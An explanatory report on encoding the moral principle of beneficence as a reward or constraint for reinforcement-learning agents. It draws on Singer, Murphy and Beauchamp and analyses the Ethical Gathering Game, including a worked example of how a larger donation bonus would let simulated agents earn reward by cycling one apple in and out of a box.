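# Beneficence as a Reward or Constraint for Reinforcement-Learning Agents

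## Beneficence, and how a learning agent is given a goal

Beneficence is the moral principle of acting for the good of others. Philosophers argue over how far it binds people, and doctors and medical researchers work under it as a professional rule. In recent years, a fairly small group of computer scientists has tried to build it into artificial agents that learn by trial and error, a technique called reinforcement learning. Many of their experiments run in tiny simulated worlds where agents gather food and can share it. To get such an agent to help, its designer has to express the principle in a form a computer can use, usually as a number the agent earns for helping and sometimes as a condition its behaviour must meet. In doing so, the designer has to settle questions that moral philosophers have long left open.

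### What the principle covers

Tom Beauchamp's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the principle as a statement of moral obligation to act for the benefit of others and help them further their important and legitimate interests, often by preventing or removing harm. Cullity's *Beneficence*, a 2007 chapter for a handbook of health-care ethics, defines beneficence more narrowly as appropriately furthering the welfare of others, with that as the motive.

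Aiming at welfare involves an implicit choice about what welfare is. Cullity sets out three accounts. Welfare may be pleasant experience, the satisfaction of a person's desires, or things that are good for people whether or not they appreciate them, such as friendship, achievement and knowledge. Money and health are not ends on any of these accounts, because they are good for what they let a person do. The same is true of the apples in a simulated harvest. Designers count them because they are easy to count, and use the count as a stand-in for welfare.

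Beneficence, which concerns acts and rules, is easily confused with benevolence, the character trait of being disposed to benefit others. Experiments with learning agents record acts, so they provide evidence about beneficence but little about the "from that motive" half of Cullity's definition.

Non-maleficence is the principle of not harming. Rules against harm forbid actions, bind everyone impartially, and can justify legal punishment, whereas rules of beneficence ask for positive action, allow some partiality, and rarely justify punishment. Some philosophers think only the prohibitions are real obligations. Beauchamp cites Bernard Gert, who treats helping as a moral ideal except in special roles such as a doctor's. The mainstream view is that both are obligatory but distinct. HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* reproduces the 1979 text in which a US national commission set out principles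 for research on human subjects. That text puts both under beneficence, which includes the rule "do not harm" and the rule to maximise benefits and minimise harms. Beauchamp and James Childress's four-principle approach to medical ethics lists non-maleficence separately, alongside beneficence, justice and respect for autonomy. The separation is worth keeping for a learning agent, because an agent that does nothing can avoid harm without helping anyone.

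Justice, finally, concerns who should receive benefits and bear burdens. The Belmont Report gives five formulas for a just division: to each person an equal share, or a share according to need, effort, contribution to society, or merit. Beneficence can conflict with justice. For example, an agent that gives its spare apples to the richest neighbour benefits someone but makes the distribution less just by at least two of these formulas.

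### Why it is hard to write down

Kant and Mill both thought of beneficence as an imperfect duty, which leaves latitude over how much to help, whom, and when. A borrower, by contrast, owes a fixed sum to a particular person, often on a particular day. The latitude in beneficence has limits. Cullity points out that a nurse may not choose which of her patients to look after, and that nobody who could easily save a person's life is free to let the person die.

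Schroeder, in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, shows why even limited latitude is awkward. A duty tells someone what they must do, so it needs an exact edge. Take any sum of money and ask whether the duty requires giving at least that much. If the answer is no for every sum, there is no duty. If it is yes for some sums, take the largest of them, and the duty is to give exactly that; the latitude over the amount has gone. One popular repair turns the duty into a menu: 1,000 dollars to Oxfam, or 2,000 to the Red Cross, or 50 hours at a food bank. Schroeder borrows the reply from Michael Stocker. On that account every duty is imperfect, because someone who owes Mary 500 dollars can also choose, say between a hundred five-dollar notes and five hundred-dollar notes. (Schroeder's own way out is to treat beneficence as a duty that groups hold, and individuals only through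 them.)

A designer who writes rewards has to be even more exact than Schroeder's argument requires, because the agent needs a number for every act in every situation. The agent can have latitude only when two ways of helping score exactly the same, or when the designer stops rewarding help beyond some point.

Some beneficence goes beyond duty. This is called supererogation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) defines it roughly as acts that are morally good but not strictly required. In the later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, David Heyd traces the word to the parable of the Good Samaritan in the Latin New Testament, where it means paying out more than is due. Beauchamp describes beneficence as a continuum that runs from weak obligations, like helping a stranger with a mild disability through a very heavy door, through strict ones, like aiding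 an injured person in the next seat after a car crash, to the acts of saints and heroes. It is a moral defect to neglect even the weak obligations but not to fall short of heroism, and where obligation ends is controversial.

An agent that maximises reward responds only to differences in reward. In a single choice, it will do the same thing whether it gets 1 for sharing and 0 for keeping, or 0 for sharing and −1 for keeping. The obvious way to encode the distinction between generosity and duty is to give a bonus for praiseworthy acts and penalise blameworthy ones, but that distinction won't affect the agent's choice.

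Beneficence also raises the question of how much the helper must give up. Peter Singer addressed it in November 1971, when refugees in East Bengal were dying from lack of food, shelter and medical care. His essay, which Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* reprints in full, rests on a principle that seems modest: if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a death. Singer notes that the principle makes no exception for distance or for the presence of others who could help, so a Bengali refugee has the same claim as the child. Followed strictly, it requires well-off people to give until one more gift would cause them as much suffering as it relieves. Singer also offers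 a weaker version, which requires us to prevent very bad things whenever we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. He thinks even this version would transform how people in rich countries live.

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, replies that the problem with principles like this is that they are unfair, not that they demand too much. A person who does their part should not have to do more because others do nothing. So each of us owes only a fair share, which is the amount that would produce the best result if everybody gave theirs. Suppose twenty apples would keep a group of hungry agents alive, and ten other agents have apples to spare. The fair share is two apples each. If five of the ten refuse, Murphy still asks the other five for only two each, which leaves the hungry agents ten apples short. Singer would ask those five for four each, provided they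 can spare four without a comparable loss.

Singer had already considered a version of the fair-share argument, that if everyone in my position gave £5 there would be enough, so I owe only £5. He answered that the conclusion follows only if everyone does give £5, and they were not going to. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), a philosophy blog post, applies Murphy's complaint to the needy. If it is unfair for givers to suffer for other people's moral failings, it is surely unfair for the needy to, and they suffer far more. This objection seems hard to answer for someone with me-first intuitions, though Beauchamp grants that Murphy is right, at an intuitive level, that one person's obligations do not grow merely because others shirk theirs.

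Beauchamp reports one influential attempt to define a duty to help in emergencies. A person must help when someone else risks significant loss to a basic interest, when the person's action is necessary to prevent that loss and likely to succeed, and when it brings no significant risk or burden to the helper and the benefit outweighs whatever burden remains. A designer could almost program this rule, but would still need to put numbers on "significant" and "likely". Beauchamp finds no agreement on even a single principle that sets the general limits of beneficence, so designers have to choose a limit themselves. In the Ethical Gathering Game, a simulated world where agents can donate apples, the limit is the number of apples an agent needs to survive.

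### States, actions, rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent is in some *state*, a description of its situation (where it stands, how many apples it holds). It picks an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in the Barcelona doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, describes learning as many repetitions of this loop, through which the agent arrives at the behaviour that accumulates the most reward. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the optimal policy is the one that accumulates the most reward. With a single learner, the states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from state to state make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

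What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of its rewards over time with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the immediate reward, $r_1$ the next one, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent with two moves left can eat a small apple now, for a reward of 1, and find nothing afterwards. Or it can walk past, earn 0, and eat a bigger apple worth 2 on the next move. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the first plan returns $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ and the second returns $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, so the agent walks past the small apple. With the same rewards but $\gamma = 0.4$, the future counts for less, so the second plan returns only 0.8 and the agent eats the small apple.

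The simplest learning methods keep a table whose entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving as well as possible afterwards. After each move, Q-learning shifts the entry a little way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state $s'$. If every entry is visited enough times and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the table converges, and the agent can follow the optimal policy by choosing the action with the highest entry in each state. Large worlds need a neural network in place of the table, and the proof of convergence then no longer applies.

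Other agents' welfare plays no part in any of this unless the designer puts it into the reward.

### Several agents at once

When several agents learn in the same world, the environment is a Markov game. Each agent has its own reward, but the next state and everyone's rewards depend on what all the agents do, so an agent's best policy often depends on the others' policies. In game theory, a set of policies, one per agent, is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent could raise its own return by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. A policy is *dominant* if it is at least as good for the agent as any alternative, no matter what the others do.

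A one-move example shows how this differs from what would be best for the group. Two agents each decide whether to give the other an apple. Giving lowers the giver's reward by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. Each cell lists the row agent's reward first, then the other agent's.

| | Other gives | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Keeps** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In either column, an agent gets 1 more by keeping the apple than by giving it away, so keeping is dominant and the only equilibrium is for both agents to keep. Yet both would do better if both gave. Situations with this structure are called social dilemmas. If the designer adds a reward $w$ for each act of giving, giving becomes dominant as soon as $w$ is greater than 1, the amount the giver loses by giving the apple away.

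Dominance is a stronger result than equilibrium. When helping is worthwhile only if the other agent also helps, as when two agents lift a gate that is too heavy for one, both helping can be an equilibrium even though helping is not a dominant strategy, because an agent that helps alone wastes its effort.

### Adding a moral goal to an existing one

An agent in these experiments usually has a job already, such as collecting apples or reaching a destination. Rodríguez Soto divides adding a moral value into two tasks. *Reward specification* is deciding which acts or outcomes earn ethical reward, and how much. *Ethical embedding* is combining that reward with the agent's individual reward into a single reward, so that the agent's best policy is an ethical one.

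His running example is the Public Civility Game, in which two agents move along a narrow path towards their goals and a piece of garbage blocks one of them. That agent can throw the garbage out of the way and perhaps hurt the other, wait for the other to leave and push the garbage gently aside, or carry it to a bin. In a simplified calculation, he sets the individual reward at 10 for arriving as fast as possible and 5 for arriving late, and the ethical reward at +1 for using the bin and −1 for throwing. Pushing the garbage aside is morally neutral, so its ethical reward can be 0. He does not specify an individual reward for pushing; this report uses 7, since pushing takes some waiting but no trip to the bin.

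Let $V_0(\pi)$ be policy $\pi$'s return from the individual reward, and $V_e(\pi)$ its return from the ethical reward. There are three common ways to combine them.

The *weighted sum* multiplies the ethical part by an ethical weight $w$ and adds:

$$\max_\pi \; V_0(\pi) + w\,V_e(\pi)$$

The agent prefers the bin to throwing only if $5 + w$ exceeds $10 - w$, which means $w > 2.5$. Rodríguez Soto calculates the weight this way, where a designer might otherwise find it by trial and error. The required weight depends on the individual rewards. If arriving fast were worth 20, the agent would need a weight above 7.5 to choose the bin.

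A *lexicographic ordering* does without a weight. With ethics first, it finds the policies that do best on the ethical return and lets the individual return choose among those only:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_e} V_0(\pi), \quad \text{where } \Pi_e = \arg\max_{\pi} V_e(\pi)$$

The agent uses the bin, and would even if speed were worth a million. This is harsher than Singer's view in one respect, because the smallest ethical gain outranks any individual loss, whereas Singer compares what the helper loses with what the needy gain.

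A *constraint* sets a minimum $c$ for the ethical return and leaves the agent to its own business beyond that:

$$\max_\pi \; V_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } V_e(\pi) \ge c$$

With the numbers above, the three methods choose as follows.

| Method | Throw | Push aside | Bin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w = 2$ | 8 | 7 | 7 | Throw |
| Weighted sum, $w = 3$ | 7 | 7 | 8 | Bin |
| Lexicographic, ethics first | ruled out | ruled out | 5 | Bin |
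| Constraint, $c = 0$ | ruled out | 7 | 5 | Push aside |
| Constraint, $c = 1$ | ruled out | ruled out | 5 | Bin |

The constraint with $c = 0$ is a simple form of non-maleficence, in which the agent must do no harm but may otherwise pursue its own goals. Raising $c$ to 1 makes a duty of what was praiseworthy but optional. A constraint can therefore express the line between duty and supererogation, which is hard to do with a bonus, but the designer still has to choose where to draw it. The other two methods, the weighted sum and the lexicographic ordering, are closely related, because when a world has finitely many states and actions, a large enough finite weight always makes the weighted sum reproduce the lexicographic choice.

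None of these formulas can fix a bad specification. If an agent earns a bonus for every item it puts in the bin and gets no penalty for taking items out, it can collect bonuses indefinitely by emptying and refilling the bin. Giving the bonus more weight strengthens the incentive to do this. This is called *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

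Most researchers in this field still work on the reward. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases and narrowed 605 results to 62 relevant papers by one count and 48 by another. They list 22 papers that modify the reward function, eight that modify the policy, and only three under constrained or safe reinforcement learning. They also found that research teams seldom test their agents in the same environments. The only family of examples to see much use was the fair sharing of resources among several agents, where the usual measure is whether the community can support all its members.

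### Measuring whether anyone is better off

Researchers need a way to judge the result that does not depend on the reward they wrote themselves. Four measures are enough for most of the experiments. The *survival rate* is the share of agents that reach the survival threshold, the number of apples an agent needs to live. *Total welfare* is the sum of what all agents have. The *outcome of the worst-off* is the holding of the agent with least. The *Gini ratio* measures inequality: for $n$ agents with holdings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a mean holding of $\bar{x}$, it is

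$$\frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2 n^2 \bar{x}}$$

The Gini ratio is 0 when all agents hold the same amount and close to 1 when one agent in a large population holds everything. Its maximum for $n$ agents is $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.8 for five, so Gini ratios from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable.

The measures can disagree badly. Here are three groups of four agents, with a survival threshold of five apples.

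| Holdings | Survival rate | Total welfare | Worst-off | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0% | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 20, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 38 | 6 | 0.28 |
| 30, 10, 2, 2 | 50% | 44 | 2 | 0.52 |

Everyone in the perfectly equal group starves, and the group with the most apples loses half its members. Everyone survives only in the middle group, which has neither the most equal distribution nor the most apples. The Gini ratio corresponds to the first Belmont formula, an equal share for each, while the survival rate is closer to the formula based on need. A drop in the Gini ratio after training is therefore weak evidence of beneficence unless the poorer agents also end up with more.

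## The Ethical Gathering Game: rewarding agents for donating surplus apples

In the Ethical Gathering Game, two agents pick apples and can put some of them in a donation box. One agent is worse at picking and often starves without help. The game's designers added a reward for donating, and both agents survived when trained with it. The game is based on two older ones in which agents could not give anything away.

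### Two older games about apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind made the original Gathering Game to study how conflict arises between self-interested learners (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). Two players share a grid where each apple is worth a reward of 1 and grows back after a fixed time. A player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. A hit doesn't change either player's reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the other is gone. After 40 million steps of training, players fired more when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer. When apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, players had no motive to fire and did not learn to.

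Leibo and colleagues treated frequent firing as defection and leaving the other player alone as cooperation. This standard is easy to meet, because a player who never fires counts as a cooperator even if the other player gets no apples. Medical ethicists would call this kind of cooperation non-maleficence, and the game has no action that would count as beneficence.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which players can ruin the supply of apples. Apples grow back faster near other apples, and if agents strip a patch bare, nothing grows there until the game resets. At first the agents moved at random and did well. After about 900 games they had become such good pickers that they emptied the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.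 The harvest then recovered, but only because agents learned to knock each other out with the beam, which left fewer of them picking at a time and gave the apples time to grow back. The total harvest ended slightly above its original level without any agent having helped another, so a rise in total welfare is poor evidence of beneficence by itself.

### Adding a donation box

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, gave the agents in the Gathering Game unequal abilities and added a box where agents can donate apples or take them. They also removed the problem of depletion. (They say that apples in the original game stop growing once every apple cell is empty, but in Leibo and colleagues' game apples come back on a timer. The rule they describe is closer to the commons game.) An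 empty apple cell now has a 5% chance of growing an apple at each time step, as long as no agent is standing on it. Greedy picking therefore can't destroy the supply, and sharing is the only moral problem left in the game.

The grid is 4 by 3 squares, and apples grow on three of them. An agent picks up an apple by stepping onto its square. If both agents step onto the same apple at once, the more efficient agent, Agent 2, always gets it. Each agent starts with no apples and needs ten to survive. Apples are never used up, so an agent that reaches ten keeps at least ten unless it gives some away.

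The box holds at most 1, 5 or 15 apples, depending on the version of the game. It has no position on the grid, so an agent on any square can donate to it or take from it, one apple at a time. If both agents try to take the last apple in the box, one of them gets it at random. Apart from donating and taking, an agent can move in four directions or stay where it is.

Each agent learns with a table of values, which would need more than 5 million states to track exact apple counts if 40 apples grow and the box holds five. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore grouped the counts into categories. Each state records whether the agent has no apples, too few, exactly ten, or a surplus, and whether the box is empty, holds one apple, holds several, or is full. It also records where both agents are and which cells have apples. This makes 18,432 states, few enough for ordinary Q-learning.

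The coarse view leaves out how many apples the other agent has, so Agent 2 learns when to give without observing whether Agent 1 is hungry. At most it could infer something from the box emptying. Agent 2 could not directly follow a rule like Beauchamp's for emergencies, which requires a person to help when someone else risks a significant loss, because it cannot observe that risk.

### Where the two-part reward comes from

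The ethical reward in this game has one part for duties and another for praiseworthy acts. This split comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022). The paper starts from a gap in older moral theories, which classified acts as obligatory, prohibited, or merely permitted, with permitted acts being neither good nor bad. In the mid-twentieth century, J. O. Urmson and Roderick Chisholm argued that this leaves out supererogatory acts, which are good but not required. If they are right, a full description of an act must include how praiseworthy or blameworthy it is, as well as where it falls on a scale from forbidden to required.

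In the 2022 paper a moral value is therefore a pair. One half is a set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges some action. The other half is an evaluation function $E$, which gives an action a score between −1 and 1 for how strongly it promotes or demotes the value. The two must agree, in that a prohibited act needs a negative score and an obligatory act can't have one. The ethical reward for doing action $a$ in state $s$ is then

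$$R_e(s,a) = R_N(s,a) + R_E(s,a).$$

The normative part $R_N$ is −1 for each norm the agent breaks, either by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory. The evaluative part $R_E$ is the action's score if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. An action that is blameworthy but permitted carries no penalty, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did not want to restrict the agent's choices further.

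By their definition, an agent behaves ethically only if it breaks no norm *and* acts in the most praiseworthy way available. The second condition sits badly with the philosophy behind it, because an agent that passes up a good but optional act fails this definition. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues admit in a footnote that the definition seems too restrictive. They defend it as an assumption their theorems need, comparable to the assumption in game theory that rational players always maximise their utility. That is a fair defence of a theorem. Still, the distinction between duty and generosity remains in the notation and disappears from the behaviour. (They also count beneficence itself among the supererogatory acts, whereas Beauchamp's continuum starts with things people are obliged to do.)

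### What each act earns

The Ethical Gathering Game has one norm, which prohibits an agent from taking from the box when it already has enough, and one praiseworthy act, donating a surplus apple.

| Part of the reward | When the agent earns it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Picks up an apple | +1 |
| Individual | Has fewer than ten apples (every time step) | −1 |
| Individual | Gives an apple away | −1 |
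| Ethical, normative | Tries to take from the box with ten or more apples | −1 |
| Ethical, evaluative | Donates with more than ten apples, to a box that isn't full | +0.7 |

The designer multiplies the two ethical entries by the ethical weight $w$ and adds them to the individual ones. The amounts and the weight are the same for both agents because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues thought it unfair to reward one agent more than another for the same good deed.

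A donation from surplus thus earns $0.7w - 1$, which is positive only if $w$ exceeds about 1.43. Using a method described in the next section, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues computed weights of 2.2 for the box that holds one apple, 2.6 for the box that holds five and 1.9 for the box that holds fifteen. With these weights, an agent gains 0.54, 0.82 and 0.33 respectively from each surplus apple it donates.

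The rewards in the table also determine how much a helper must give up. An agent with exactly ten apples loses 1 by donating and gets no bonus, so it has no incentive to go hungry for another's sake. This demands less sacrifice than Singer's strong principle. Above ten apples, though, the reward favours giving away every spare apple as long as the box has room.

Agent 2 can keep thirty apples while Agent 1 starves without breaking any norm in the table. It would only miss some bonuses. Agent 1's hunger lowers only Agent 1's reward, and Agent 2 earns the same 0.7 for donating an apple whether the apple saves a life or sits in the box until the game ends.

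### Both agents survive

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained the two agents separately with Q-learning for 60,000 games of 1,500 steps each, then tested them in 50 games of 400 steps. They estimate that, on average, about 20 apples appear in 400 steps if both agents always stand on apple cells and about 60 if neither ever does, so there should usually be enough to keep both alive. For comparison, they trained a pair of agents on the individual reward alone. The apple counts below are averages at the end of the test games.

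| Version | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Left in box | Both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Box of 1 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box of 5 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box of 15 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The ethical reward clearly improved survival, the outcome that matters most in this world. Both agents survived in 20 of the 50 games without the reward and in every game with it. If Agent 2 always survived, the share of individual agents that survived without the reward would be 70%.

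The agents also learn to behave sensibly. Agent 2 first collects ten apples for itself and then starts to fill the box, and Agent 1 takes apples out until it also has ten. Agent 1 then gathers for itself and donates when there is room. Nobody assigned these roles, and they change with the agents' circumstances.

Without help, Agent 1 fell only 1.5 apples short of the threshold on average, so a few donated apples were enough to save it. Even the smallest box works because Agent 1 needs so little help and Agent 2 can refill the box each time Agent 1 empties it. A game in which Agent 1 could pick almost nothing would be a harder test of the reward.

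The box helps only if agents have a reason to use it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also trained agents that ranked the two rewards lexicographically instead of adding them together, with a box that held up to five apples. When the ethical reward came first, both agents survived, although Agent 2 ended with about five fewer apples than under the weighted sum. When the individual reward came first, neither agent used the box and only Agent 2 survived.

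The Gini ratios in the table are twice what the formula in the previous section would give, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a version corrected for small groups. For two agents, it is the difference between their holdings divided by the sum of their holdings. For the first row that is $(34.5 - 8.5)/43.0 \approx 0.6$. The correction lets the ratio reach 1 when one of two agents has everything. It does not change the ranking of the four versions. Neither formula counts the apples in the box.

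### Fifteen apples that feed nobody

Those uncounted apples turn out to be important. Adding up the columns of the table gives the following totals.

| Version | Held by the two agents | Including the box |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Box of 1 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Box of 5 | 36.5 | 41.5 |
| Box of 15 | 27.0 | 41.9 |

The agents collect roughly the same number of apples in every version, but with the largest box they together end up with 27.0 instead of 43.0, a fall of 37%. Of the 16 apples they no longer hold, 14.9 are in the box. Survival is already 100% with a box that holds one apple, so the extra donations don't save any more agents.

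Once both agents have ten apples, further donations can't help either of them. Neither can take from the box without breaking the norm, and neither will be hungry again, because nothing consumes apples. In one test game that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trace step by step, with the box of fifteen, Agent 1 took its last apple at step 197, but Agent 2 went on donating until step 292. Agent 1, which by then had enough apples, also donated at steps 220 and 267.

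Donating is the right choice under the agents' reward, because they earn the bonus whenever they donate to a box with room in it, and a box of fifteen has room for a long time. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call the three versions low, medium and high beneficence, because a larger box leaves more scope for donations. Yet both agents finish with fewer apples in the high-beneficence version than in the low one (12.4 against 15.5 for Agent 1, and 14.6 against 27.5 for Agent 2). The Gini ratio is also best with the largest box, but it falls from 0.28 to 0.08 mainly because Agent 2 has put its surplus where nobody can get at it, and the worse-off agent loses about three apples.

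The individual reward gives an agent +1 for every apple it picks, including the thirtieth, and −1 for every apple it gives away. When surplus apples stay in the box, the donors therefore lose reward and nobody benefits. One could object that surplus apples are worthless anyway, which is right if survival is all that matters, and the three box sizes are then equally good. A better defence of a full box is that it is a reserve against bad times, but agents in this game face none after their tenth apple. If they ate their apples, or if newcomers arrived with none, a stock of fifteen might be the most beneficent thing in the game.

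The obvious fix is to pay the bonus only when a donated apple reaches an agent with fewer than ten. This would tie the reward to benefit, but it would defeat the main aim of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which is to make ethical behaviour a dominant policy. They illustrate dominance with a state in which both agents have a surplus and the box is partly full, where a donor earns $0.7w - 1$ whatever the other agent chooses. If the bonus depended on someone taking the apple, a donor facing an agent that never used the box would lose 1 for each apple it gave and receive no bonus. It would do better to keep its apples, so donating would no longer be dominant. It is much easier to guarantee that agents donate than that they help, because helping also depends on another agent taking the apple.

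### Donating the same apple twice

A bonus for every donation also gives an agent an incentive to donate an apple, take it back and donate it again. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do not discuss this. The following calculation is this report's own and is based on the published rules, not on an experiment.

The rules allow an agent to cycle between donating an apple and taking one back. It can donate whenever it has an apple and the box has room, and it can take whenever the box has an apple. Both actions work from any square, so the cycle takes two steps and no walking. Only the penalty deters a well-fed agent from taking, and the agent can't avoid it while cycling for bonuses. It can take without penalty when it has fewer than ten apples, but it earns no bonus until it has eleven. To get from ten to eleven, it must either pick an apple or take one in violation of the norm.

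For an agent with eleven apples, donating one and taking it back earns

$$(0.7w - 1) - w = -0.3w - 1,$$

which is a loss at any positive weight. With $w = 2.6$, the agent loses 1.78 each time round. The published reward is therefore safe from this trick, and the results above stand.

Now suppose the bonus were 2.34 instead of 0.7. The same cycle would earn

$$(2.34w - 1) - w = 1.34w - 1,$$

which is a gain once $w$ exceeds about 0.75. At $w = 2.6$ an agent would make nearly 2.5 every two steps by moving one apple in and out of the box. Honest picking can't compete, since the three apple cells together grow at most 0.15 apples per step on average. Discounting changes the break-even point a little. The agents discount by 0.8 per step, and an agent that finds the box full has to take before it can donate, so it profits only if $w$ is above about 0.92.

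(One detail of the rules is unclear. The paper's example of payoffs for two agents with surplus gives $-w$ for taking, with nothing for the apple gained, but the description of the box mentions a reward for the agent that receives an apple. If taking did earn +1, the cycle would still lose $0.3w$ with the smaller bonus, and with the larger one it would gain $1.34w$ at any positive weight.)

The value 2.34 comes from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who use it as their example of a change to the bonus that would make no difference. By their theorem, multiplying the penalties by one positive factor and the bonuses by another leaves the ethical equilibria unchanged. If the cycle yields a net gain at 2.34 but not at 0.7, something must be wrong with applying the theorem to this game.

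The problem lies in the theorem's definition of an ethical policy. A policy qualifies only if it does as well as possible on the penalties alone and as well as possible on the bonuses alone. Multiplying the bonuses by a positive number doesn't change which policy collects the most of them, so a policy that is best on both counts stays best at any scale. The proof is sound, but it applies only when such a policy exists.

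If an agent has a surplus, the box is full, the other agent stays put, and no new apples come within reach, the agent can either leave the box alone or keep taking and donating forever. With a discount factor of 0.8, the unweighted ethical returns are as follows.

| Policy | Penalties | Bonuses at 0.7 | Sum at 0.7 | Bonuses at 2.34 | Sum at 2.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the box alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
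| Take, donate, repeat | −2.78 | 1.56 | −1.22 | 5.20 | 2.42 |

At either scale, leaving the box alone minimizes penalties, but cycling earns more bonuses. No policy does best on both, so strictly speaking this game has no ethical policy and the theorem does not apply. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that an agent collects the most bonuses by donating its surplus while there is room and otherwise leaving the box alone. They overlook that an agent can earn more bonuses by incurring penalties.

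In practice, their method adds penalties and bonuses together instead of optimising them separately. It finds the policy with the best total, then looks for a weight that makes agents follow that policy. With a bonus of 0.7, the best total comes from leaving a full box alone, as the designers intended. With a bonus of 2.34, it comes from cycling, and the method would then find a weight that makes cycling worthwhile. A designer could avoid this by setting the weight by hand, for instance to 0.6, where an ordinary donation earns 0.40 and a full cycle loses 0.20. The method would not choose that weight, because it is looking for one that makes agents cycle.

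The 2022 version of the theory had a safeguard against this, perhaps by accident. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues kept the evaluation of any act between −1 and 1 and set the penalty for breaking a norm at 1. One bonus could not outweigh one penalty, so the net ethical reward from a donate-and-take cycle could not exceed zero. The 2023 definition drops the upper limit and requires only that bonuses not be negative. The old limit would have allowed a bonus of 0.7 but not one of 2.34.

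Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to solve the problem of what to reward. They assume that someone has already specified the ethical reward, call the one in this game illustrative, and recommend that an ethics expert oversee the design in any real application. They note that agents will pursue a wrongly specified reward as though it were right. They also describe their main contribution as theoretical and the experiment as an illustration of it. These caveats cover the apples left in the box, since a different specification could have discouraged pointless donations, but not the claim about 2.34, which concerns the method itself. An ethics expert who relied on that claim could approve the idea of a bonus for donating, leave its size to the engineers, and end up with two agents passing the same apple in and out of a box.

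## How much the ethical reward must count, with two agents and with five

An algorithm sets the ethical weights in the Ethical Gathering Game by solving the *embedding problem*, which is to find the smallest ethical weight at which the policy that earns an agent the most reward is also ethical. Agents keep their apples if the weight is too small, but an imperfect learner may focus on donating and neglect its own harvest if the weight is far too large. Researchers have proved that a suitable weight exists for small worlds. They use approximate methods for larger ones, and have tried these with five agents.

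### One agent and some garbage

In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, solved the problem for a single agent. They wanted the agent to learn an *ethical* policy in the strict sense used above, one that is best on penalties and best on bonuses. If $V_N(\pi)$ is policy $\pi$'s return from the penalties and $V_E(\pi)$ its return from the bonuses, this requires

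$$V_N(\pi) = \max_{\rho} V_N(\rho) \quad \text{and} \quad V_E(\pi) = \max_{\rho} V_E(\rho).$$

Several policies may be ethical. The *best-ethical* policy is the one among them with the highest individual return. For example, suppose two agents fill a donation box equally fast and the box stays full. One then stands in a corner, while the other goes back to picking apples. Both policies may be ethical, but only the second could be best-ethical, because picking apples earns the agent a higher return.

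This is a lexicographic ordering with ethics first. A solution to the embedding problem achieves the same result by adding the rewards together, so an ordinary learner can find it.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the method with a version of the Public Civility Game in which the agent gets 20 at its goal and −1 everywhere else. It also gets a bonus of 10 for putting the garbage in the bin and a penalty of 10 for throwing it at the other agent. Across all weights on the ethical reward, only three policies are ever best.

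| Policy | Individual return | Penalties | Bonuses | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Obey the norm, ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Use the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

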